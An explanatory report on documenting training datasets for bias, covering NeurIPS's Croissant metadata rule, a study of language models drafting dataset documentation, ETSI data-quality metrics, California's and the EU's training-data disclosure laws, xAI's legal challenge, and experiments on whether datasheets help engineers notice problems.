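Dataset makers have more reason to fill in the fields if they can't publish without doing so. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, already required authors in its track for papers on datasets and evaluation to supply a Croissant file. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the file must now include Responsible AI metadata. They hope the rule will reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions.

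An early version of the conference's guidelines listed 20 fields for authors to complete where relevant. The final version from NeurIPS has eight compulsory items:

- limits, including any uses the authors advise against
- known or suspected biases, and how they may affect a model
- personal or sensitive information
- intended uses
- social impact
- whether any of the data are synthetic
- the datasets from which this one derives
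- how people or software collected, cleaned and annotated the data

The shorter list is easier to comply with, but it no longer has a separate field for annotators' demographics. Authors must describe the labelling teams, but could do so without mentioning anyone's age, gender or native language. For a dataset of toxic comments, that omission could hide the main source of bias.

In the item on intended uses, authors have to state what real-world concept the data are meant to measure, give evidence that the data measure it, and list uses for which they have no such evidence. Someone submitting hospital bills as a measure of illness would have to justify that choice, and trying to do so might expose the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found.

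Enforcement is weaker. An online validator checks that the file is complete and correctly formatted, and reviewers check that the Responsible AI information is there. Missing answers may lead to rejection, but neither check establishes whether an answer such as "no known biases" is true. Reviewers can access the data, or a sample of a large dataset, so they could investigate a claim they doubt. It is unclear how often they will, since an audit takes far longer than checking a form.

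The rule also covers few datasets. It applies to papers in one track of one conference, while people created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025.

### What dataset papers leave out

*CroissantMiner*, from October 2026, offers a baseline for judging the new rule. Arda and colleagues searched 602 papers that introduced datasets, mostly popular ones on Hugging Face, for the information that belongs in 30 Croissant fields, 20 of them Responsible AI fields. They began in January 2026, before the NeurIPS deadline, so the papers show what authors disclosed without the rule.

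A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filled in the fields from each paper. For 102 papers, at least three people checked every entry against the text. The other 500 records are unreviewed. On average, a paper had information for 19.2 of the 30 fields (64.0%). The table shows the share of papers that covered some of the fields most relevant to bias.

| Field | 102 checked records | 500 unreviewed records |
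|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Limits | 95% | 90% |
| How annotators worked | 93% | 85% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Dates of collection | 26% | 21% |
| Missing data | 13% | 5% |

Nearly every author mentions uses and limits, which any paper would discuss. Far fewer include the facts an outsider would need to investigate the data. Without collection dates, for instance, nobody could repeat the check that exposed the error in ProPublica's COMPAS file.

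The unreviewed column should be read with caution. Its figure for known biases is 25 points lower, perhaps because the 500 papers disclose less or because the model missed some disclosures. The model may also have recorded disclosures that weren't there, since Arda and colleagues found that models tend to write something even when a paper doesn't provide the information. The field for whether a dataset is still being updated was filled in for 100% of the checked papers but only 8% of the others, because the instructions required human reviewers to decide in every case. That field alone accounts for almost a third of the difference in average coverage between the two groups.

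A filled field can also contain very little. For MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for testing language models, the checked entry for annotators' demographics is "Graduate and undergraduate students". This counts as documented but would fall far short of Bender and Friedman's data statement. However, the study counted only what was in the paper, so a dataset could have a blank field even if its card describes its annotators in detail.

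### Drafting documentation with language models

Arda and colleagues also tested how well 24 systems based on language models could fill in the fields, using 88 of the checked papers. An answer earned 1 point if it was correct, half a point if it was partly correct and none if it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall average, 0.709, at a cost of about 13 cents per paper. (They left its predecessor, which had drafted the reference answers, out of the ranking.)

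Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.687 on the 20 Responsible AI fields, many of which require combining facts from several parts of a paper. It scored 0.98 on intended uses but 0.73 on annotators' demographics, 0.66 on known biases and 0.53 on sensitive information. Newer models may do better. The scores could be slightly too high, because another language model graded these fields. In a test on 200 answers, many chosen for difficulty, the grading model agreed with human graders 71.5% of the time and usually gave the higher score when they disagreed.

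Splitting the work into several specialised steps made the results worse. A single reading of the whole paper missed 2.4% of the Responsible AI information present, while systems that split the work missed 11% to 15%. For MMLU, one of these systems left the annotator field blank even though it had listed the students under data collection.

Given these error rates, Arda and colleagues recommend that a model write a draft and the dataset's creators correct it. This should save time, and it could help with old datasets whose creators have moved on. But people checking a draft are inclined to accept it. When Arda and colleagues had reviewers check ten papers again, changing only the starting draft from Claude Sonnet 4.5's to GPT-5.4's, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930 and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Dataset creators with a deadline may be even less critical, particularly of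 a plausible paragraph about bias that saves them from writing one.

A model can't extract information that was never recorded. The checked papers lacked the information for 35.6% of the Responsible AI fields, compared with 11.9% of the basic ones. If the makers of the hypothetical skin dataset never wrote down why they chose two private clinics, a model can only leave the reason blank or make one up. Making one up is worse, because readers can see from a blank that the reason is missing.

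Automation also defeats one purpose of Gebru and colleagues' datasheet questions, which was to make people rethink their plans before collecting data. By the time a model processes the finished paper, the data has already been collected.

### Declared fields and computed measures

A Responsible AI field contains what someone declares about a dataset, but software can measure some faults directly from the data. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets out 18 such measures. ETSI hopes to develop the report into a formal standard.

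Some of the measures would have exposed real problems. For example, ETSI defines redundancy as the share of records that are duplicates. Developers could have calculated this for BookCorpus before training any models and found the repeated books without waiting for a datasheet.

Measuring bias is harder. ETSI's formula for "representation bias" divides the rate of favourable outcomes in a disadvantaged group by the rate in a reference group, and treats a result below 0.8 as a possible sign of bias. ETSI tried it on the Adult dataset, where 10.9% of the women and 30.6% of the men earn more than $50,000:

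10.9% ÷ 30.6% ≈ 0.36

Despite its name, this measure compares the groups' labels, not how well each group is represented. Women make up only 33% of the records ETSI used, but the ratio would be the same if they made up 1% or 60%. The labels also depend on an arbitrary $50,000 threshold, and the ratio doesn't show whether a gap comes from a fault in the data or a real difference in pay.

ETSI has a separate measure called coverage, the share of expected categories that appear in the data. Adult scores 100% for race because all five census categories are present. A dataset of 9,996 white people and one person from each of the other four categories would also score 100%. Someone who saw only the score might think the dataset was diverse. A plain statement from the dataset's maker that "almost everyone is white" would prevent that mistake.

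Adult also scored 100% for label quality. ETSI based this score on the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, fewer than 0.5% of the records, all of whom had the high-income label. ETSI acknowledges that checking incomes properly would require another source, such as tax records, which public datasets rarely include.

Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that ETSI's working group has built an open-source tool to score any dataset on the 18 measures. But several of the formulas need facts from outside the data, so the tool can't replace documentation. For example, ETSI's measure of lineage is the share of important data elements whose history someone has written down. A dataset gets the top score if all of these elements have complete written histories, even if some of the histories are false.

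Makers' descriptions of a dataset and measures computed from it work best together. A count can show that a dataset is less balanced than its maker declares, and the maker can explain a number that would otherwise mislead. Neither Croissant's Responsible AI fields nor ETSI's 18 measures include a score for how accurately a model can guess people's group from their other features, so both can miss proxies for group membership.

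## California's and the European Union's training data disclosure laws

NeurIPS can reject a paper that lacks Responsible AI metadata, but the companies behind the most widely used AI models can release them without publishing a paper. For years these companies also decided for themselves what to reveal about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard for the industry, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. The two averages aren't fully comparable because the research centre Stanford CRFM added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored some of the 13 companies for the first time, according to its page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index came out in December 2025, a few weeks before California's disclosure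 law took effect.

### California's twelve headings

California's law, AB 2013, covers generative AI, meaning systems that create content such as text, images, audio or video. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers such a system to Californians, even for free, has had to post documentation of its training data online. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and applies to companies that substantially modify a system as well as those that build one. The documentation must cover data used for testing as well as training. Systems used only for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are military and national security systems available only to federal agencies. The full text is in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

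The documentation must include a "high-level summary" with twelve items. The table lists them alongside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a single statement of fewer than 300 words that covers all of the company's systems.

| What the law asks for | What OpenAI's statement gives |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from unnamed partners, and material from users, "human trainers" and researchers |
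| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" (words or pieces of words, and their equivalents in other media) |
| Types of data, or types of labels if there are any | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content; nothing on labels |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright |
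| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | No direct answer |
| Personal information | Possibly some |
| Aggregate consumer information | Possibly some |
| Cleaning and other changes, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

None of the twelve items covers which people, languages or places the data represent. Only the fourth covers labels, and a developer can satisfy it by naming the kinds of label, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". OpenAI does not name the kinds of label it uses. It discloses that it has human trainers, but not who they are, what they judged or what instructions they followed.

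The law firm Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* reports that Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the bill's main sponsor, wanted consumers to be able to "better evaluate if they have confidence" in a system. But OpenAI's statement contains nothing relevant to whether ChatGPT will understand a speaker of Nigerian English as well as it understands an American.

The law does little to prevent such thin answers because, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out, it doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. Another firm, Goodwin (2026), expects many developers to model their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston argues from the formatting of Anthropic's disclosure that a chatbot wrote it. Formatting is weak evidence, and a machine-written disclosure could still be accurate, but if Johnston is right, the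 company put little effort into documenting its own data.

### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. These models can do many different tasks, and companies build them into chatbots and other products. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives several reasons for the rule, chiefly copyright and data protection. Another is that companies that build products on a model should be able to assess how diverse its data are and take steps against discrimination.

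The template requires less information than this aim needs. Providers describe the languages in the data, but have to mention "demographic specificities" of the data as a whole only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. They report the amount of text, images, audio and video in three very broad ranges, and do not have to reveal the mix of sources. Datasets that people labelled for the provider count as "other sources", which need only a general description. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses the term "specification gap" for this kind of mismatch between a disclosure law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose.

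The section on scraped websites requires more detail. Providers must describe the geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics of what they scraped, and list the top 10% of website domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Outsiders could use such a list to begin estimating where the pages came from, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4.

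OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not list the domain names that the template asks for. It gives types of site instead, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The Commission's notice may have encouraged this by describing the list as a summary "in narrative form", although a footnote and the template itself make clear that providers should give actual names.

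The GPT-6 Astra summary is still more informative than OpenAI's California statement. It lists Common Crawl as a source but doesn't specify which of its many snapshots OpenAI used. It also discloses that three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, produced some of the training data, so a developer who knows of a bias in one of those models has a reason to test for it in the new one.

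The summary covers who is represented with one sentence about languages, which describes "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" for the EU's official languages and others. It also lists broad geographic coverage as an aim, but doesn't report whether OpenAI achieved it. On labels, it states that OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of office work, but not how many there were, where they lived or what they earned. OpenAI also filtered the data for quality and safety, but the summary doesn't describe the criteria. Such filters can skew a dataset, as C4's word list did.

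### Eighty summaries and their grades

Most providers published their summaries only when they faced a real threat of fines. Providers of new models have had to publish a summary since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce this duty only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

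For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found only five summaries. They wrote 242 checks to grade each one on transparency (whether it is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). Their colleagues at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab keep a running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now has 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to need one.

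GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The highest grades went to smaller developers that release their models openly, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. So a nearly complete summary is possible, though it may be easier for a developer with less to lose by describing its sources.

The lab's review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), gives examples of evasive answers. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Anthropic stated that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. Microsoft stated that it "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Google covered whole families of models with one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often showed important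 differences between related models.

These grades mainly reflect how well a summary helps people enforce their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A summary could list every website and get a good grade without showing how well the data represent women or older people.

### Article 10 and biased data

A bank's credit model is neither generative nor general-purpose, so it needs no training data summary in California or the European Union. Such a model instead falls under Article 10 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI, including software used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

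The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must then take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on. Developers must also consider how they labelled the data and what they assume the data measure. NeurIPS authors must likewise state what their data measure, but neither disclosure rule requires this.

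Article 10 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rule because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

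The same regulation makes it easier to audit AI systems for bias. Companies often need information about people's ethnicity or health for these audits, but European privacy law restricts its use. The AI Act already let makers of high-risk systems use this information to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The new regulation extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to makers and users of other AI.

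Article 10, the European rule that deals most directly with bias, does not itself require developers to publish what they find, so the public is least likely to see its results.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to PPC Land, xAI asked the court in January for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law until the case ended.

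xAI made three constitutional arguments, which AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI contends that the law takes its trade secrets, which lose their value once competitors can read them. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth. The undefined term "high-level" gives the last complaint some substance.

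Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the court found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as an injunction requires. The court did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which falls short of the required likelihood but suggests that he did not think the case hopeless.

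xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the law remains in force in the meantime. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported California on behalf of the group and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society organisations.

OpenAI's statement makes the trade-secret argument harder to accept. If fewer than 300 words of general description satisfy AB 2013, the law makes companies disclose very little. xAI's worry is more reasonable if the law requires more detail, but no court has yet decided how much it requires. In Europe, xAI has published training data summaries for at least two of its models, and both received grades in the C range.

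### Will Orr's objection

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026), who studies how people make datasets, argues that more detailed disclosures would not be enough. He agrees that the first statements are vague, and adds that they give no way to compare how different companies' data might affect particular groups. His main objection is that knowing what is in a dataset "provides little insight into *why* it was included". People who want to challenge a decision need to know that someone made it, and why.

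His example is the web crawler, the program a company uses to collect pages. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Existing research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. A list of the websites collected might show this skew, but readers could not tell whether it came from the web itself or from a crawler setting that an engineer could change.

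The argument draws on interviews with people who make datasets. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, describe the work as messy and dependent on circumstances. (Crawford also co-wrote "Excavating AI".) Their interviewees struggled to weigh the benefits of a larger dataset against its drawbacks, lacked resources, relied on shortcuts for gathering data and judging their quality, and were unsure who was accountable for the result. *Building Better Datasets* (2024) uses interviews with 18 dataset creators to make seven recommendations, which cover documentation, privacy and consent. Interviews like these can show what kinds of decisions go unrecorded, but not how often the largest AI companies make them.

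Orr adds that people usually write documentation afterward, which makes an improvised process look more orderly than it was. His own remedy has a similar weakness, since a company could just as easily invent good reasons for its choices. AB 2013 already requires developers to explain how their data serve a system's purpose and why they cleaned the data, and OpenAI answered both questions with generalities. Miceli and colleagues proposed that annotation projects keep a dated log of changes to instructions, which would be harder to fake because people write it during the work.

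The European Commission deliberately left much of what Orr wants out of its template. Its notice treats exactly how providers curate their data as commercially sensitive, and the template's section on removing illegal content expressly excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable.

Orr may underrate how much a dataset's contents alone can reveal. The auditors of LAION and C4 found serious faults without interviewing anyone, although they had the data and not just a summary.

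### Secrets, lawsuits and a first step

Supporters see the summaries as a beginning. The Commission calls its template a "minimal baseline" and can revise it. A March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that the European rule could become the biggest breakthrough yet in transparency from AI developers, who had disclosed more before competition intensified. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* notes that without such rules, journalists and researchers have to study open developers' datasets as a stand-in for those of closed ones. The Washington Post analysed C4 because it could not analyse ChatGPT's data. The number of summaries has grown from five to 80 in less than a year, and critics can now complain to a regulator about specific answers.

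Developers have two main reasons to keep those answers short. One is that a competitor that knew exactly which sources a company used, and in what proportions, could reproduce its training data. The European template accommodates this concern by requiring very little information about licensed data, on the grounds that copyright owners already know about their own contracts.

The other reason is copyright. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that people commonly cite the threat of lawsuits to explain why developers now share less about their data. Naming a newspaper's website in a summary could give its publisher evidence for a lawsuit. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, and in December 2025 a lawyer for the company urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright owners whether training data includes their works, according to Bloomberg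 Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

Protecting trade secrets and avoiding copyright claims are not strong reasons to withhold everything that matters for bias. Annotators' ages, home countries and pay would be of little use to a competitor and no use to a copyright lawyer. The shares of different languages and regions in the data are more sensitive because they are part of how a developer builds its model.

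A developer could disclose such details to a regulator without revealing them to its rivals. The AI Act lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality authorities, request documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their work. Once Article 10 applies, an authority investigating a hiring system could ask to see how its developer had examined the data for bias. A rejected job applicant would still have to persuade the authority to investigate.

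## An experiment on whether engineers with a datasheet notice more

Documentation can make a model fairer only if the people building the model read the documentation, notice the problem and act on it. In her University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether they notice. She gave 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning a troubling project and recorded them as they planned it. Eleven of them, chosen at random, also got a datasheet.

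### The jewellery shop

The project came from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops. Thieves had learned to avoid the cameras on the ceiling, so the chain wanted to hide new ones at eye level and needed software to find faces in the footage. It hoped to identify repeat offenders later, and perhaps one day suspicious behaviour. Boyd built several ethical problems into this plan, including shoppers' privacy and the risk of punishing people for crimes they had not committed.

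Another problem was that the training data was skewed toward white people and men. Boyd had deliberately chosen the 171 images this way from FFHQ, the face dataset whose makers never asked for consent, but she told participants that the images were a random sample of a larger dataset. She estimated that 89% of the images showed white people and 5% showed people who were not white, while 71% showed men and 24% showed women.

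Boyd wrote the datasheet by answering Gebru and colleagues' questions with facts about FFHQ, and invented some details so that nobody could look up the original. In the section on uses, Boyd warned that the dataset might not represent the population in skin colour, age and gender, and that even a representative dataset might have too few very dark-skinned faces for the software to work well on them.

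Participants worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. They did not know the study was about ethics. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and only later asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When a participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
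| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Boyd had worried that people would ignore the datasheet, but 10 of the 11 read at least some of it. The one who didn't was also the only participant who never raised an ethical issue.

Four people raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, two about privacy and two about bias. Both remarks about bias responded to passages on how the images were selected, not to the explicit warning. One engineer stopped at a claim that someone had checked the sample for "basic demographic representativeness", and pointed out that image software often has trouble with skin tones. This fits Bender and Friedman's view that a plain description of the data can be enough to make readers think about bias, though two remarks are very little evidence.

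Another engineer read the whole datasheet in order, at first joking about not caring about much of it. After reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it, the engineer said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." A datasheet can also reassure people too easily. A third engineer took its existence as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns, but still went on to read it critically.

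Looking at the images was a poor substitute for reading about them, as only one person in each group raised their first issue while viewing them. One engineer without a datasheet mentioned *Coded Bias*, a face recognition project by Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, before opening the images. After looking at them, the same engineer thought they were "almost uniformly distributed", apparently without noticing how few of the faces were not white.

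### Seven against four

About 64% of the people with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of the others. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. Boyd did not report a Fisher's exact test, but applying one to her counts gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22. This means that if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Researchers usually want that figure to be below one in 20. If the true rates were 64% and 33%, a study would need roughly 40 to 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold.

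Boyd counted any ethical issue, including privacy and the danger of false accusations. The difference is even smaller for biased training data, the problem that matters most here. Five people with a datasheet and four without raised it unprompted, so six of the 11 people whose datasheet identified the imbalance did not mention it while they worked. Boyd's figures for this issue are inconsistent, since the table adds up to 17 people and the text gives 15.

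The experiment tested a favourable case, because most real documentation would help readers less than Boyd's datasheet did. The datasheet was complete and explicitly described the skew, whereas even the most popular dataset cards on Hugging Face had only a short section on social impact, biases and limits.

The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were in the news every day. Both groups saw the same news, so it can't easily explain a difference between them, but it may have led more people in both groups to think of bias than would have a year earlier. None of the participants was Black, so the study did not include the people most affected by errors in face recognition.

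Boyd also seems to have classified the remarks alone, since she mentions no second coder, and she could see from the screen recordings who had a datasheet. Some remarks were hard to classify. When a participant called face recognition "scary", she counted it as noticing an issue, but she did not count an example of misuse that a participant mentioned without objecting. She reports that everyone who made these ambiguous remarks later raised a clear issue, so the counts of seven and four would not change. But because of the ambiguity, she could not compare how many minutes people took to notice an issue. The dissertation's abstract still states that engineers with datasheets noticed issues "earlier", which is true only in the sense that more of them did so before the interview.

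All 12 people without a datasheet raised an issue when Boyd interviewed them, three before she mentioned ethics. They may have noticed problems while working but thought them irrelevant to the task. Boyd accepts this, but argues that a datasheet would still be useful if it made engineers see such problems as part of their job. A manager could achieve much the same by asking engineers whether they have noticed any problems, which takes less work than writing a datasheet. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people soon answer "no" out of habit to a question that appears on every form.

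### Disagreement over the remedy

At the end of the interview, Boyd told every participant about the imbalance and asked what they would do about it. Four people proposed replacing the dataset at some point in the session, and all four had a datasheet. Boyd suggests that knowing where the data came from gave them the confidence to reject it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between the groups. This looks more convincing than the main result, but Boyd's research questions were about noticing and understanding problems, not about decisions, and a researcher who compares enough outcomes will usually find one that stands out. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether, a more drastic response than replacing the dataset.

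Ten people described what a better mix of faces would look like, and three of them named two different goals.

| Goal for the new mix | With a datasheet | Without one | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the shops' locations or customers | 3 | 1 | Groups that are rare among customers stay rare in the data |
| Have equal numbers from each group | 0 | 4 | Someone has to decide what the groups are |
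| Match the US population | 1 | 1 | Minorities stay scarce, and the shops' customers may differ |
| Match the criminal population | 0 | 1 | Arrest records partly reflect where police patrol |
| Make accuracy similar for every group | 2 | 0 | Measuring this takes enough test images of each group |

These goals lead to very different datasets. Suppose one in 50 customers is a dark-skinned woman. A set of 1,000 images that matched the customers would include 20 of them, while a set with equal numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned men and women would include 250. Three of the four people who wanted to match the shops' customers had the datasheet, which warned that a representative dataset could still have too few dark-skinned faces. They may have missed the warning or disagreed with it. One of them also wanted similar accuracy for every group, which might require a different mix.

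The proposed methods varied just as much. Eight people proposed collecting more data. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, but one of them dropped the idea because facial features also differ. One participant with a datasheet suggested deleting the images on which the software did badly. Deleting them from the test data would hide the fairness gap without closing it.

Engineers also disagreed about which mistakes were worse. One without a datasheet asked whether recovering a $500 ring was worth putting someone's life at risk by calling the police on the wrong person, while one with a datasheet preferred extra false alarms to missing a thief. Even if both learned from a datasheet that the data included few dark-skinned people, they would still build different systems. Many participants worried about privacy, yet only two considered doing anything about it.

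Nobody in the experiment trained a model, so it cannot show whether the engineers who noticed the imbalance would have built fairer software.

### Writing documentation at work

Boyd wrote the datasheet herself, and her participants had 25 minutes with little else to do. In a company, busy employees have to write the documentation, and their colleagues have to find time to read it. Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied how practitioners write documentation in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022). In the same summer as Boyd's experiment, they interviewed 14 people at a large technology company and asked them to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used.

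Of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one was consistently detailed. Its author spent one or two hours on the answers and several more recording where the company already kept the information. Others gave one-line replies, and one described a dataset's labels by writing only that the comments were labelled. When people didn't know an answer, they often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague to check anything.

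No single employee knew a dataset's whole history. People who trained models often couldn't explain how others had collected the data, and people who worked closer to data collection had trouble answering questions about cleaning and labels. A datasheet written by someone in one group could therefore miss a fault the other group knew about.

The participants also had trouble seeing how the questions related to harm. They wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether they should. Five answered with some version of "no" when asked if there were tasks for which nobody should use their data. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to expose bias, because a reader might assume that answer came from an investigation.

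Heger and colleagues warn that their study does not evaluate datasheets. They gave participants all 51 questions in a Word document, although Gebru and colleagues had advised adapting the list. Ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that grow continuously, which the questions don't suit. Still, companies that give employees a long form and little time can expect similar answers.

One participant, who wanted documentation to take as little time as possible, said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, heard the same complaint from other companies. They interviewed 24 people at AI platform companies, large technology corporations and consulting firms, 10 of them based outside the United States. Engineers said that documentation did not count towards promotion and took time from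 building products. A startup founder called documentation a "luxury". Chang and Custis had chosen people whose jobs already involved documentation, so the average engineer is probably even less keen to document their work.

Employees value documentation when it saves them trouble. One team in the study by Heger and colleagues started recording where its data came from after a missing history made a dataset useless. An engineer told Chang and Custis that being able to look up earlier work saved a lot of time. But a record that helps a team find and reuse data may contain nothing about who is missing from the data.

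Engineers can't be relied on to read documentation any more than to write it. Almost everyone in Boyd's experiment opened the datasheet, but they had no colleague to ask about the data. At the company that Heger and colleagues studied, people often glanced at the documentation and then arranged a meeting, and some admitted doing this. Those who do read the documentation may not find enough information in it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

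### Four routes to better governance

Many more teams have proposed documentation formats than have studied their effects. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 formats for documenting data, models or whole systems, along with 22 studies of how people use such documents. The only test they list for 26 of the formats is filling in the template for a real or imaginary case, and they list no test for another four.

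From the proposals, Winecoff and Bogen identified four ways documentation could improve how organisations manage AI. The studies revealed obstacles to each.

| Route | How documentation could help | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing later users | Developers learn where data came from and which uses they don't suit | Hurried writers leave gaps or copy answers from other projects |
| Helping teams communicate | Engineers, lawyers and designers work from the same facts | Non-specialists misread technical documents, and outsiders may have nobody to ask |
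| Prompting ethical reflection | Writers and readers stop to think about who could be harmed | People may not recognise a risk, or may lack the power to act on it |
| Improving work in general | Having to justify decisions makes people more careful, and auditors can check the records | Forms kept apart from people's usual tools contain more errors |

Copying is especially harmful because a copied answer looks complete. Pushkarna and colleagues saw copying with Google's Data Cards, and Winecoff and Bogen found it in other workplaces. If a hospital team reused another hospital's description of its patients, a developer reading it would have no reason to suspect that it was wrong.

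Even employees who recognise a problem and write it down may be unable to fix it. In one of the studies, people who discussed how to label data knew that race doesn't divide neatly into separate categories. Their organisation used such categories anyway because of business demands, and better documentation would only have recorded that decision.

Winecoff and Bogen find limited direct evidence that documentation improves governance. They cite Boyd's experiment as evidence that datasheets encourage ethical reflection, but note that people without a datasheet often saw similar problems when asked, and that both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan. A more encouraging study of Wikipedia communities found that people made better-informed decisions about AI systems when they discussed their values and the trade-offs as part of documentation, though the discussion may have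 helped as much as the document.

For their review, Winecoff and Bogen selected the studies they expected to be most informative instead of searching for every study that met fixed criteria, so they may have missed some evidence. They also grouped documents about data with documents about models, though the two could work differently. Most of the studies observed people at only one point in time, so they could not show whether documentation improves with practice or whether a warning eventually changes a product.

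An extension of Boyd's experiment could test that last step. Researchers would give many teams the same skewed dataset. Some teams would also get a datasheet written by an ordinary company team, others would get a short prompt to consider who might be harmed, and the rest would get neither. Each team would then train a model, and the researchers would measure its fairness gap on a balanced set of test images the teams had not seen.

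## Experiments on whether correcting the data makes models fairer

Researchers can test whether a correction works without involving engineers, by changing one property of the training data, training a model on each version and comparing the fairness gaps. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they changed the hospital algorithm's label, but the companies whose systems improved after *Gender Shades* never revealed exactly what they had changed.

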